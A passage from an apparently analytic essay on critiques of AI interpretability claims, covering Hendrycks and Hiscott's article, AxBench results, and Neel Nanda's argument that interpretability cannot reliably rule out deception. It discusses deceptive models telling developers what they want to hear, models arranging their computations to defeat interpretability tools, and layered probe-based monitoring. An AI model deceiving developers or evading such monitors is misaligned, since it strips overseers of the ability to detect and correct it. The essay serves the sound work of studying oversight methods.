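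They then review a decade of methods that first excited people and later disappointed them. One example was a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear theme until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Another was a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which months of work produced an explanation that partly broke down when the question format changed. They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

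This goes too far. They count generated pictures of what a neuron responds to among the failures, but Borowski and colleagues had found that such pictures help people predict a network's responses, though less than ordinary photographs do. One published version of the article reproduces an image from that study.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons without trying to find the role of each part. Hendrycks helped develop it. They mention that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at DeepMind, but not how representation engineering had performed in AxBench four months earlier. Wu and colleagues had included linear artificial tomography, a technique from the original work on representation engineering. It scored 0.13 for steering and 0.71 for detection, against 0.17 and 0.70 for SAEs. Some other representation engineering techniques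 may work better, but Hendrycks and Hiscott should have told readers about these results when recommending the switch.

Two readers commented under the newsletter edition. One recommended his own geometric theory of language models. The other, who had studied a small model trained on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, agreed that single features were disappointing, since removing 13 of 15 had almost no effect. But removing groups of features that were active together had a much larger effect, and he thought this blurred the line between the two approaches. His objection is interesting, but one unreviewed study of one small model is weak evidence.

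### Nanda on deceptive AI

Nanda made a narrower argument in a post prompted by Amodei's essay. He no longer believed that interpretability was the way to make very powerful systems reliably safe. Many people in AI safety hold that view because a deceptive model can output whatever its developers want to hear, but its internal computations should be harder to fake.

His main reason is that it is hard to prove a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one would teach researchers something important, but if they search and find nothing, the model may be honest, or the mechanism may be in the part they don't understand. Nobody knows whether understanding 90 percent of a model would be enough, or even 99.99 percent. Current tools also miss concepts, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

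He thinks tests of a model's behaviour have equally deep problems, so he would combine them with interpretability. A probe that needs little compute could monitor every conversation and trigger a slower, more compute-intensive check when it detects something suspicious. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three checks that each catch 90 percent of deceptive models would reach that figure if their failures were independent. The failures probably wouldn't be independent, because a model capable of fooling one check has a good chance of fooling the next.

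Nanda calls his forecast a very strong statement and says he is not that confident in it, partly because future AI systems may do interpretability research themselves. The forecast is still the most useful public correction of the "brain scan" idea, because governments and customers can learn from it to treat a clean result as mildly reassuring.

### When the critics were wrong

Nanda's post originally set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. On rereading Amodei's essay, he found that it did not explicitly make that claim. He changed the framing, apologized, and added a note about the change near the top of the post, before the argument. Critics of brain scans were rarely able to correct their work so quickly. Thomas Nichols and his colleagues waited weeks before a journal agreed to correct their sentence about 40,000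 studies.

The article by Hendrycks and Hiscott exists in two versions, both dated 15 May 2025. The opening of the newsletter version states that Google DeepMind was deprioritizing "its work on mechanistic interpretability". On the website of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the article, the same sentence refers only to work on SAEs. The website version is correct, because Smith and colleagues had listed other interpretability projects they meant to pursue, such as studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive.

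Neither version carries a correction notice. An editor may have fixed the website and left the newsletter alone, but neither page shows which wording came first. A subscriber who read only the newsletter would have believed that one of the largest AI laboratories had given up on the field, and that belief would make the rest of the article more persuasive. Later that year, Nanda and others at DeepMind did give up trying to completely reverse-engineer large models, in favour of more practical goals, but they still called the new plan interpretability.

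### Why there is no joint letter

Critics of SAEs had better access to the evidence than the 17 neuroscientists of 2007, who could object to the reasoning about Romney and the amygdala but didn't have the scans. Wu and colleagues could download the Gemma models and the SAEs and measure how well the method worked. They couldn't do the same for Golden Gate Claude, the most famous demonstration, because Anthropic's model was closed. The most thorough corrections therefore concern Google's open models.

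The neuroscientists worked at universities and were criticizing a column partly written by employees of a company, whereas many of the people best qualified to criticize interpretability claims work for AI companies. Nanda works at Google, so when he disagrees with Amodei he is contradicting the head of a competitor, and his post begins with a disclaimer that the opinions are his own. Nobody has shown that working for an AI company keeps researchers quiet, and the frankness of the DeepMind team suggests that it need not. But an employee who wants to correct his own company's announcement is in a harder position than a professor who writes to a newspaper.

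The two groups also wrote for different readers. The 2007 letter ran in the newspaper that had printed the claim, in language a general reader could follow. Smith and colleagues wrote for people who already knew what an SAE was, and so did nearly everyone who replied to them. Hendrycks and Hiscott did write for the public, but they argued against a research programme and didn't address individual headlines.

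Interpretability researchers do not appear to have published any joint letter objecting to an exaggerated public claim. They may not see a need for one, since any of them can post an objection within the hour. A forum post reaches other researchers well, but it is much less likely to reach someone who has just read, in an article by a company that sells AI tools, that researchers can now read Claude's thoughts.
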